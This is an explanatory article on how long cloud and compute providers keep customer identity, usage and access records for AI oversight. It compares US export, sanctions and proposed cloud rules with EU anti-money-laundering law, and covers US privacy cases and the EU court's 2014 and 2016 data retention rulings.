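# How long to keep cloud computing customer records: AI oversight and the EU data retention rulings

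## What compute providers record about their customers, and why retention is disputed

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power, such as a cloud company or a data-center operator. For billing, it keeps records of who its customers are and what they bought. The most capable AI models need more computing power than most developers own, so a provider often knows who ran a large project, when, and on how many machines. Governments have taken an interest in these records for that reason, but how long providers should keep them is disputed. The dispute involves fundamental rights in the European Union, whose highest court ruled in 2014 and 2016 against laws that made telecom companies keep records on all their users. No court has yet ruled on a duty to keep records of rented computing power.

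### Renting chips and measuring a training run

Large AI models run on specialized chips, known as AI accelerators or GPUs, which data centers link together by the thousand. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' chips. When a lab rents chips, a separate firm has a record of what the lab used, but if the lab and the data center belong to the same group, only that group has records.

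Compute rentals range from an hour to several years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 market report by a semiconductor research firm, divides them into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four or five years, which AI labs dominate. Providers usually offer the shortest rentals at a posted price and negotiate the longer ones with each customer.

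A training run is the computation that produces a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Computation indicates capability because models trained with more of it have generally been able to do more. It is also easier to observe than other signs of capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a large run needs physical facilities that draw a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that operations are countable in a way that data and algorithms are not.

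Lawmakers have therefore set compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. This threshold is a rough measure of capability. Ansari points out that it is fixed while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Ansari also found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical means of checking them. A provider's records could be used to check those figures.

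Two invented customers will serve as illustrations. A company rents 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, and a researcher rents one H100 for the same 90 days. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula by which a provider can turn either rental into an amount of computation:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

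Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. The figures below assume a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, 40 percent utilization, and a price of $2.35 per chip-hour, which SemiAnalysis recorded for one-year H100 contracts in March 2026.

| | Company | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | 1 |
| Chip-hours over 90 days | 10.8 million | 2,160 |
| Approximate cost | $25 million | $5,100 |
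| Estimated computation | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP |

The company's total is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but at 25 percent utilization instead of the assumed 40, it would be just below. The researcher would need about 790 years to reach the threshold.

### The records and what they show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the information compute providers hold about their customers, based on conversations with providers and on their privacy policies. Providers collect most of it in the ordinary course of business, for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

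Providers collect identity records when a customer opens an account and pays for it. These include names, addresses, contact details, card or bank details, tax numbers and sometimes identity documents. The researcher may have needed little more than an email address and a card. The company will have dealt with a sales team, and the provider will have checked that it could pay. These records connect an account to a person or a legal entity, but they do not show what the customer did with the chips, and they may be false or incomplete. A shell company, for example, can hide its owners. The customer named on the contract may also not be the user. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who divided up their chips and sublet them, and it describes large cloud companies that sign for capacity and then sell it on to an AI lab.

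Providers keep usage records because they charge by the chip-hour. The records cover the type and number of chips, the hours, the location and the charges. Heim and colleagues judged this the hardest information for a customer to falsify, since the provider generates it and has a commercial interest in getting it right. Usage records show only the most compute a training run could have used. The company's 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP might have gone into one large model, several small ones, or running a finished model for paying users (inference). Even a customer who only trains models does a good deal of trial and error first. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, estimate total use at two to four times that of the final training run. On that estimate, the company's final run took between 4 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the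 EU threshold, although its total use was above it. An investigator who had only these records could justify asking questions but could not prove that a duty applied.

Access logs record who connected to an account, from which internet address and at what time. Providers keep them to detect intruders and fraud. The logs can distinguish between engineers who share a company account, and they may show that a customer's staff always connect from a different country than the one in its stated address. They do not show what the chips were computing, and an internet address identifies a connection more reliably than a person. For a customer who is a single researcher, three months of logs show roughly when and where that person worked.

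Customer content is the code, training data and models that customers put on the provider's machines. Only this content could establish conclusively what a customer trained. Providers promise not to look at it except to keep their systems running or when the law requires it, and some sell "confidential computing", which is meant to make it technically impossible for them to look. In its cloud privacy notice, Google (2023) distinguishes customer data from "service data", the account, payment, configuration and usage information that Google collects or generates. The proposals for oversight concern the kind of information Google calls service data, not customer content.

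### Providers as record keepers

The idea that regulators should rely on these records took its present form in the two papers by Heim and his co-authors. Egan and Heim credit an earlier call by Microsoft for customer checks in AI, and they cite a 2021 US executive order that told the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify and record who opened accounts, to combat cyberattacks.

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are and who ultimately owns them. Compute providers would do the same for customers whose computation passes a threshold. They would collect proof of incorporation and lists of directors, along with the birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each owner and key employee. They would also keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for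 example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the company in the example would trigger those warnings on about day 29 and day 46 and cross the threshold on day 58, while the researcher would stay far below it.

Heim, Fist and colleagues widened this into four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. Record keeping is the least demanding for the provider because it requires no active checking. They expected it to show governments where AI development is heading and to link large-scale use to real people and firms. It would also let investigators work out who was responsible after an incident, and this last use depends most on how long providers keep the records.

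Their central technical claim is that a provider can estimate the size and type of a customer's work without reading its content. The formula above is enough to estimate size, and Ansari rates billing records as usable for oversight today, though each provider sees only its own customers. Type is harder to estimate. An order for thousands of chips on a fast shared network suggests training. A large training run also tends to keep its chips steadily busy, move data between them in regular patterns and exchange little with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such measurements to tell apart AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They add that researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

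Newer experiments identify the type of workload more accurately, but not from records that providers normally hold. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single chip and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell for some workloads they had deliberately disguised. A provider can calculate the size of a job from an old invoice years later, but it can recover the job's type only if someone took measurements while the chip was running and kept them.

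In the United States, the proposal briefly became policy. An executive order of October 2023 set out to make providers identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips as of July 2026. They write that if the government chose to set limits, it could use audits of allocation logs and billing records, with a report on each customer's computation twice a year.

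### Keeping, seeing and deleting

Arguments about retention often confuse keeping a record, accessing it and deleting it. Keeping a record means the provider still has it, whether or not anyone looks at it. Access means an authority gets to see it. Deletion means the provider can no longer produce it. The retention period runs from a stated event, such as the creation of the record or the closing of the account, until the record is deleted.

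A rule about one of these acts does not settle the others. A provider might keep the company's usage records for five years without any official asking for them. Or it might report the rental to a regulator in the first week and delete its own copy soon after the last invoice, while the regulator keeps its copy under whatever rules bind it. Heim and colleagues generally preferred that providers hold the information themselves and release it only under existing legal powers such as a warrant, though they thought automatic reporting might suit large training runs. Google's notice sets separate conditions for disclosure and deletion. It also states that copies remain in encrypted backups for a limited period after the data leave Google's active systems, so deletion takes time.

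### The rights at stake and the dispute

Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data and requires anyone who handles them to do so fairly, for specified purposes and on a lawful basis. A law may limit either right, but only so far as is necessary and proportionate. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Charter means and can annul EU legislation that breaches it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the day-to-day rules for personal data, including storage limitation, which means that an organization may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose for holding them requires. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so records of the researcher's chip-hours are personal data and the company's usage records generally are not, although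 the names and home addresses of its directors are.

The argument for keeping records longer is that investigators cannot use records that have been deleted. Google's 2023 notice listed retention periods of up to 180 days for most service data, longer for some security and fraud data, and typically at least five years for payment records. If an investigator first asked about the company's rental a year after it ended, the invoices would still exist under those periods, with a name and an amount, but most of the technical records could be gone unless the provider had already suspected abuse.

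But the longer records are stored, the more chance there is that they will leak or be put to a new use. Providers are targets for hackers, and an archive of owners' identity numbers and home addresses would be worth stealing. Usage records are also commercially sensitive, since a rival could infer from them when a company had started on a new model. Governments may also want more than they first asked for. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse and overreach, and note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), citing the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports the objection that customer checks by cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules. That objection is too broad as a general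 statement of EU law, because compatibility depends on which records a rule covers, whose they are and how long providers must keep them.

Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a handful of very large customers, nearly all of them corporations, and so excludes people like the researcher. But a developer who wants to avoid notice can split a project across many accounts or several providers, keeping each below the threshold. Heim and colleagues concede that smaller amounts of computation may matter for detecting this. To catch such a developer, a retention rule would have to reach well below the threshold, and the lower it reaches, the more records providers would have to keep on ordinary customers.

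## How long existing rules require records to be kept

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law in force that sets a retention period specifically for compute providers' customer records. The US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024 but is not known to have adopted it. Other rules cover some of these records indirectly, when the chips have crossed a border or a customer is under sanctions. The closest European comparison is anti-money-laundering law, which requires banks to identify their customers much as Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to. AI developers must separately keep documents about their own models.

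| Rule | Who keeps what | What starts the clock | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US customer identification proposal (2024) | US cloud providers: identity records and access logs of foreign customers | Closing of the account, or last access | At least 2 years | Proposal only |
| US export rules, Part 762 | Parties to exports and related transactions: contracts, correspondence, financial and other records | Latest of the export, a known reexport or transfer, or the end of the transaction | 5 years | In force; remote-access rule added November 19, 2026 |
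| US sanctions rules, 31 CFR 501.601 | Anyone who engages in a transaction under the sanctions rules: a full record of it | The transaction | At least 10 years | In force since March 12, 2025 (5 years before that) |
| California SB 1047 | Operators of very large clusters: records of their customer checks | Not specified | 7 years | Vetoed September 2024 |
| EU anti-money-laundering law | Banks and similar firms: customer checks and transaction records | End of the business relationship, or a one-off transaction | 5 years, with up to 5 more | In force; a new regulation applies from July 10, 2027 |
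| EU AI Act, Article 54 | EU representatives of foreign developers: technical documentation | Release of the model on the EU market | 10 years | In force since August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it: earlier versions of model documentation | Release of the model on the EU market | 10 years | Voluntary |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Large developers: safety protocol and test results | End of the model's deployment | 5 years | Signed December 2025, since amended; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

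How long a record must be kept depends on both the length of the retention period and the event that starts it. If a customer keeps an account open for four years after a transaction, a rule requiring records to be kept for two years after the account closes preserves the record of that transaction for six years. A rule of five years from the transaction would let the provider delete it a year sooner.

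### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, set out the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The notice describes how foreign hackers rented US servers, used them to steal data or spy, and then moved quickly to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track who their customers were, so a legal demand for records did not necessarily give investigators a name. Training large AI models became a further concern after the executive order of October 2023.

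*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces draft text that would have required US providers to find out whether each customer, and everyone who controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it, was a US person. If they all were, the provider would have had no further obligations under the rule. For every other customer, the provider would have had to collect a name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number. To help check who controlled the account, it would also have had to collect the IP addresses from which the customer reached or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The provider would have had to keep all of this, along with copies or descriptions of identity documents and notes on how it had resolved any discrepancies, for at least two years after the account was closed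 or last accessed.

The proposed duty had no size threshold and covered free trials. It would have covered a researcher living in France who rented a single H100 from a US provider, but not a US-owned company that rented 5,000 chips. The proposal would have applied to only some customers in the United States, but to nearly all of US cloud companies' customers in Europe.

The two-year period is a minimum, and it starts only when the customer leaves. If the French researcher kept the account for eight years, the provider would have to keep the earliest access logs for ten. The clause is also unclear about accounts that customers stop using but never close, because "closed" and "last accessed" give different dates and the text does not specify which one counts.

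The retention clause does not cover usage records, which are the hardest for a customer to falsify. A separate part of the proposal would have required providers to report to the department when a foreign person's transaction could allow the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have identified the customer and the training run, but the provider would not have been required to keep records of the chip-hours used. An investigator who doubted the report two years later would have had to rely on whatever the provider had kept for billing.

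Industry raised its main objections before the department drafted the rule. In September 2021 the department asked for views on customer identification and received 21 comments, which the 2024 notice summarizes. Most commenters who addressed cost expected it to be substantial. Some expected the scheme to fail because capable attackers know how to get around identity checks. Providers had no common set of customer data, since most normally asked only for an email address and a means of payment. Commenters also wanted assurance that handling customer data under the rule would comply with the GDPR, and some warned that restrictions on foreign customers would send business to cloud companies abroad.

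Commenters objected less to retention itself than this list suggests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many supported data retention across a broad range of providers' products. Many also wanted US law enforcement to regain access to domain registration data that had become harder to get since the GDPR. The objections were mostly to breadth and expense, and the department responded by letting providers tailor their checks to their size and risk and by offering exemptions to those with good programs against abuse. On the GDPR, it said only that the rule should be consistent with international obligations, either because the data were not protected or because an exemption applied, without specifying which data or which exemption. The GDPR allows processing on the basis of a legal obligation only if the obligation is in EU or member state law, so a US duty would not qualify.

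The evasion argument is strong against identity records but weaker against access logs, because the provider creates those itself. Even if a customer gives a false name, genuine connection times can still help an investigator link two accounts.

President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports. The customer checks are based on a separate order from January 2021. AGORA still listed the whole document as a proposal in March 2025, and no final rule is known to have followed.

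### Export controls and rented chips

For years the US export rules did not cover renting computing power, so *Part 762*, their record-keeping chapter, placed few requirements on compute providers' customer records. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

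The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026, a few months after Avellar and Grunewald described it. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

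"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip, TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800. In Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lawyers converted the quota in an earlier export rule at the same rate, equating 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end AI chips. The new threshold is therefore:

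12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100-class chips

The 5,000-chip company would be at 79,000,000 TPP, more than six times the threshold, so the rule would cover its rental if it had a Chinese parent. A single H100 is far below the threshold. TPP measures capacity at one moment, whereas the AI Act's threshold measures computation over a whole training run. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about 380 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule can apply to a customer long before its training reaches the AI Act's threshold.

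The rule counts capacity at a single site or across "linked" data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer that rented 700 chips from each of two unconnected providers would seem to stay below the threshold at both, though this is an inference from the definition. The law firm expects comments on how the bureau adds up capacity, and the comment period is open until January 19, 2027.

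The rules for identifying customers matter most for record keeping. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. To find out which large customers have a Chinese parent, a provider has to check the ownership of all its large customers. As with the 2024 proposal, the checks therefore cover more customers than the rule targets. The threshold limits this considerably, because a provider has little reason under section 744.24 to investigate someone who rents one chip.

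The general chapter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, requires records to be kept for five years from the latest of several events, including the export of the item, any known reexport or transfer, and any other termination of the transaction. It covers exports, known reexports and transfers, and other transactions subject to the export rules. It applies to people under US jurisdiction who take part in such transactions, and to people abroad who must keep records under any part of the export rules. The records include contracts, correspondence, notes, books of account, financial records, and anything else related to the transaction.

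Applying this to a rental requires some inference. Suppose a data center in Malaysia receives chips in December 2026 and rents 5,000 of them to a customer from January to the end of March 2027. The five years end in December 2031 if only the arrival of the chips counts, but in March 2032 if the rental is part of the transaction. The gap is small here, but it would be about five years on a five-year contract. A cautious provider would count from the end of the rental, particularly because the new control also covers a later change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center that begins supplying a listed customer above the threshold needs a license at that point, even if the original export was lawful and the data center had no part in it. Data centers already supplying such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue.

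The November rule also amends Part 762, though its summary includes no new retention period. At least some of the amendment probably just removes outdated references. Part 762 lists provisions elsewhere in the export rules that require record-keeping, and several of these are license exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 framework that the bureau never enforced and has now rescinded.

Five years is a minimum here too, and an official can extend it without going to court. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security or any other government agency asks for a record, even informally, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, including after the five years are over. Such a request resembles a preservation order, which requires the holder to stop deleting specified records that already exist.

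### Keeping records as long as an offense can be charged

Most of the US retention periods are based on the limitation period, the time after an offense within which the government may bring a case. Federal law generally allows five years for both criminal charges and civil penalties, and Part 762 requires records to be kept for the same length of time. The reasoning is that as long as the government can still accuse a company of an illegal export, the company should be able to show what it did.

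US sanctions law follows the same reasoning. In April 2024 Congress doubled the limitation period for sanctions violations from five years to ten. The Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury agency that administers sanctions, then raised its record-keeping period to match, effective March 12, 2025. Anyone who engages in a transaction under the sanctions rules must now keep a full and accurate record of it for at least ten years. Anyone who holds blocked property must keep records while it is blocked and for ten years afterward. A compute provider has no such duty for an ordinary rental, but it would have one if, for example, it served a customer under a sanctions license or discovered that it had rented chips to a sanctioned company. Even without that duty, a provider may want to keep evidence of its screening for ten years to defend itself.

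The 2024 cloud proposal does not fit the pattern. It rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the two statutes whose limitation period Congress extended. Three months after the department published the proposal in January 2024, the government's time limit for bringing a case under that act rose from five years to ten. The proposed rule would have let a provider delete its records two years after a customer left. If a provider skipped its identity checks just before an account closed, it could have lawfully destroyed the evidence about eight years before the government's time to penalize it ran out.

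California's SB 1047 does not fit either. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024 for reasons unrelated to record keeping, would have applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the peak speed assumed earlier. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and retain the internet addresses and times of each access. Until the end of 2026, the bill would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, so the 5,000-chip company, at a cost of $25 million, would have been well outside it. From January 1, 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing threshold. Operators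 would have had to keep records for seven years of the steps they took and give them to the state's attorney general on request, but the clause on access logs did not set its own retention period.

Seven years is longer than California usually allows for bringing such cases. The state normally has one year to sue for a statutory penalty and three years for most other liabilities created by statute, so the drafters did not base the seven years on the ordinary limitation period. The state's later AI law, SB 53, places duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

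Retention and limitation periods of the same length may still end on different dates, because a limitation period runs from the offense, while a retention period may run from an export, a payment or the closing of an account. Part 762 deals with this by counting the retention period from the latest of several events. A federal court can also suspend the criminal limitation period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country, and the period does not run at all for a fugitive. Prosecutors would be likely to ask for foreign evidence in cases about chips in foreign data centers. By the time it arrived, a provider that investigators had not contacted might have properly deleted its own records.

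This reasoning is a weak guide to policy because a limitation period sets how late a case may begin, not how often anyone needs a particular record that late. It would require keeping both invoices and lists of login times for ten years, although an invoice shows the size of a rental and login times show when a person was at work. The reasoning also depends on there being an offense. Training a large model is lawful in itself, and an investigator may want old records to explain an accident or check a developer's compute figures without accusing anybody. The limitation period is little help in deciding how long to keep records for those purposes.

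### The five-year rule for banks in the EU

EU banks must identify their customers and keep the evidence, whether or not a customer is suspected of wrongdoing. Under Article 40 of the Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015, a bank keeps copies of the documents from its customer checks, and its records of transactions, for five years after the business relationship ends or after the date of a one-off transaction. Member states may allow or require up to five more years after assessing whether this is necessary and proportionate. From July 10, 2027, a new EU regulation replaces these provisions. It keeps the five-year period but allows an extension only case by case, when an authority requires it.

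US law sets a similar period for banks, which must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. The 2024 cloud proposal took the name "Customer Identification Program" from the US banking rules but did not adopt their five-year retention period.

The European rule sets a maximum retention period as well as a minimum. When the period expires, the bank must delete the personal data unless another law provides otherwise, which applies the principle of storage limitation. The bank also may not use data collected for these checks for commercial purposes. The US export and sanctions rules set only a minimum, so a company that keeps its records forever complies with them.

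Jonida Milaj and Carolin Kaiser argued in *International Data Privacy Law* in 2017 that even the directive's rule for banks goes too far under the EU court's 2014 ruling on telecom records. Banks must keep records on all their customers, the great majority of whom have nothing to do with money laundering. One of the court's objections to the telecom law was that it covered people with no link to serious crime. If Milaj and Kaiser are right, a rule requiring compute providers to keep identity records on all their customers could be challenged on the same grounds.

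The ruling may not carry over so directly. Banks already hold much of this information to run accounts, and a copy of a passport reveals far less about a person's life than a record of every call. Keeping transaction records is harder to defend on privacy grounds, since card payments can show where someone shops, travels and sees a doctor. The EU court has not annulled the five-year duty, and lawmakers renewed it in 2024 knowing about the ruling. The duty is the most useful European model available for compute providers, but the court has not approved it.

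### What AI developers must keep

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. This includes the training time and the computation used for training, for example as a number of floating-point operations. The act sets no retention period for developers themselves, but a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative, who must keep a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the EU market.

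The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply, fills part of the gap. Signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years from the same date. They also agree to keep the information they gather on serious incidents involving the most capable models for at least five years after the incident or after documenting it, whichever is later.

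New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, and records of the tests behind their safety assessments, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. That law has a narrower requirement, under which a developer that blacks out parts of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. The amendments probably replaced New York's longer period with one similar to California's.

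These periods have caused little argument about privacy because the documents describe models and tests and mention few people. But the documents may outlast compute providers' records. If an official asks in 2032 whether a model released in 2027 exceeded 10^25 FLOP in training, the developer's documentation should still exist, with the developer's own figure. The provider's usage records, which could have been used to check that figure, may have been deleted years earlier, since no rule in force requires providers to keep them for this purpose. The official would then be relying on the developer's word, which is the problem Ansari found in the compute thresholds.

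Another gap is that both ten-year periods begin when a model goes on the EU market, so they may never begin for a model that a developer trains and keeps to itself. A cloud provider's records start with the rental, whether or not the rental produces anything.

### Why the US Constitution does not bar compelled retention

American customers would have little constitutional basis for challenging a long retention period. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and US courts have generally applied it when an official obtains information. They have not treated a company's storage of records as a search, even when a law requires that storage.

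The leading case is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and copies of many of their checks, so that investigators could use them later. Bankers, depositors and a civil liberties group sued. The Supreme Court held that the banks' recordkeeping did not violate any depositor's Fourth Amendment rights, since the government could obtain the records only through existing legal process. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that customers had no protected expectation of privacy in those records. Two justices in the *Shultz* majority warned that much wider duties to report customers' transactions to the government might raise constitutional difficulties, but the duty to store records troubled them less.

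*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows the difference between keeping records and handing them over even more clearly. A city ordinance required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and means of payment, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. The Court struck down the inspection clause because hotel owners who refused could be arrested on the spot, without a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, and the Court left it in place. A law requiring compute providers to keep usage records for five years would probably survive too, provided that they could contest demands to hand them over.

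In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court gave customers themselves more protection. Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's mobile phone companies without a warrant, and the Court held by five votes to four that they had needed one. It noted that phone companies kept such records for up to five years, which let the police reconstruct a person's past movements almost at will. The Court treated this as a reason to require a warrant but left the companies free to keep the data, whereas a court applying EU law would ask whether anyone should hold the records for so long. Lower federal courts have mostly declined to extend the ruling to subscriber details and IP addresses, so the records that compute providers hold may not have even this protection.

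*Chatrie v. United States*, which the Court agreed to hear in January 2026, is also about access to data. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone near the scene. The justices took up whether the way police carried out the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, not whether Google should have had the data. Google had by then announced that it would move this location history from its servers to users' phones, and no federal retention law prevented the move.

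## What the EU court decided in Digital Rights Ireland and Tele2

European phone companies could not have stopped keeping their customers' location records, as Google did. The Data Retention Directive, which the EU adopted in March 2006, required every member state to make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications in case the police needed them later. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid in 2014, and in 2016 it held that EU law also ruled out national laws of the same kind. In both cases the Court treated the storage of records as an interference with fundamental rights, whether or not an official ever looked at them, which US courts have not done.

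### The 2006 directive and its challengers

The 2006 directive made an exception to the EU's 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications. The 2002 directive requires phone and internet companies to erase or anonymize traffic data (the data they process to carry or bill for a communication) once they no longer need it to carry the communication. They may keep what they need for billing until the bill can no longer be disputed or collected. Article 15 lets member states depart from the erasure rule for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, including by making companies keep data for a limited period. The 2006 directive, which followed the bombings in Madrid and London, turned that option into an obligation.

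The directive covered fixed and mobile telephony, internet access, email and internet telephony. Companies had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long, and with what service and equipment, as well as where a mobile phone was at the start of a call. They also had to keep subscribers' names and addresses and, for internet access, the customer's IP address and the times of logging in and out. The directive applied to businesses' communications as well as individuals', but not to the content. Each member state chose a retention period of between six months and two years from the date of the communication. The stated purpose was to investigate, detect and prosecute serious crime. Each state decided which crimes were serious and who could see the data.

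One challenge came from Digital Rights Ireland, a company that promotes human rights in communications technology. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-293/12, Digital Rights Ireland*, the company alleged that in about April 2002, before the directive existed, an Irish minister had directed telecom companies to retain data. It sued in August 2006 as the owner of a mobile phone it had registered two months earlier. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 other applicants brought their own cases. The Austrian Constitutional Court had doubts about the directive because nearly all the people whose data companies kept had done nothing to justify the retention. National courts cannot annul EU legislation, so the Irish and Austrian courts referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

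### The Court's reasoning in 2014

To pass the Charter's proportionality test, a law must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and go no further than necessary. It must also respect the essence of the rights it limits. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered these points in order.

The court first found that the directive interfered with people's rights both when companies stored the data and when authorities consulted it. It did not matter whether the information was sensitive or whether anyone had been inconvenienced. Because this makes an interference easy to establish, most of the argument in such cases is about whether it is justified.

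The Court found the interference particularly serious. Taken together, the records could reveal a person's daily habits, movements, places of residence and social relationships, and the directive affected practically the entire European population. Because companies stored the data and authorities used them without telling the customer, people were likely to feel under constant surveillance. But the directive left the essence of both rights intact, since it excluded the content of communications and set some rules on data security.

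The Court then accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that retention was a suitable means, because the data gave investigators additional opportunities to solve crimes. Some of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government had pointed out that criminals could use anonymous services or services the directive did not cover. The Court agreed that this made retention less effective, but not unsuitable.

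The directive failed the necessity test. EU lawmakers normally have some discretion over what a problem requires, but the Court reduced it here because the interference was so serious. The directive could limit data protection only as far as was "strictly necessary", and it needed clear and precise rules that protected people against abuse. The Court agreed that fighting organized crime and terrorism was of the utmost importance and that success might depend on modern investigative techniques, but it held that the importance of this aim could not in itself make general retention necessary.

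The first problem was the directive's breadth. It applied even to people with no evidence linking them, however remotely, to serious crime, and it made no exception for communications covered by professional secrecy, such as those between lawyers and clients. It also did not limit retention to data from a particular period, place or group of people likely to be connected to serious crime.

The directive also left access to the data almost unregulated. It set no objective limits on which offenses were serious enough to justify access or how many officials could see the data, and it did not require authorities to get approval from a court or an independent body first. It set one range of retention periods for every kind of data and gave states no objective criteria for choosing a period within it.

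The Court's last objection concerned data security. The directive let companies consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. It required them to destroy the data at the end of the retention period, but the Court found that it did not ensure the destruction was irreversible. It also did not require companies to store the data in the EU, where an independent authority could supervise them.

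The Court declared the whole directive invalid. Advocate General Pedro Cruz Villalón had suggested suspending the effects of invalidity so that lawmakers could repair the directive, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Joined Cases C-293/12 Digital Rights Ireland* (2013). An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide, but whose opinion does not bind them. The judges did not suspend the effects, and SCL's *Data Retention Directive Declared Invalid* (2014), a legal news report, reported that the invalidity applied from the date the directive came into force.

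### The Swedish and British laws

The judgment did not automatically invalidate the national laws that states had passed to implement the directive, and lawyers disagreed about what it meant for those laws. The Court had listed all the directive's faults before striking it down, but did not say whether the breadth of retention alone would have been enough to invalidate it.

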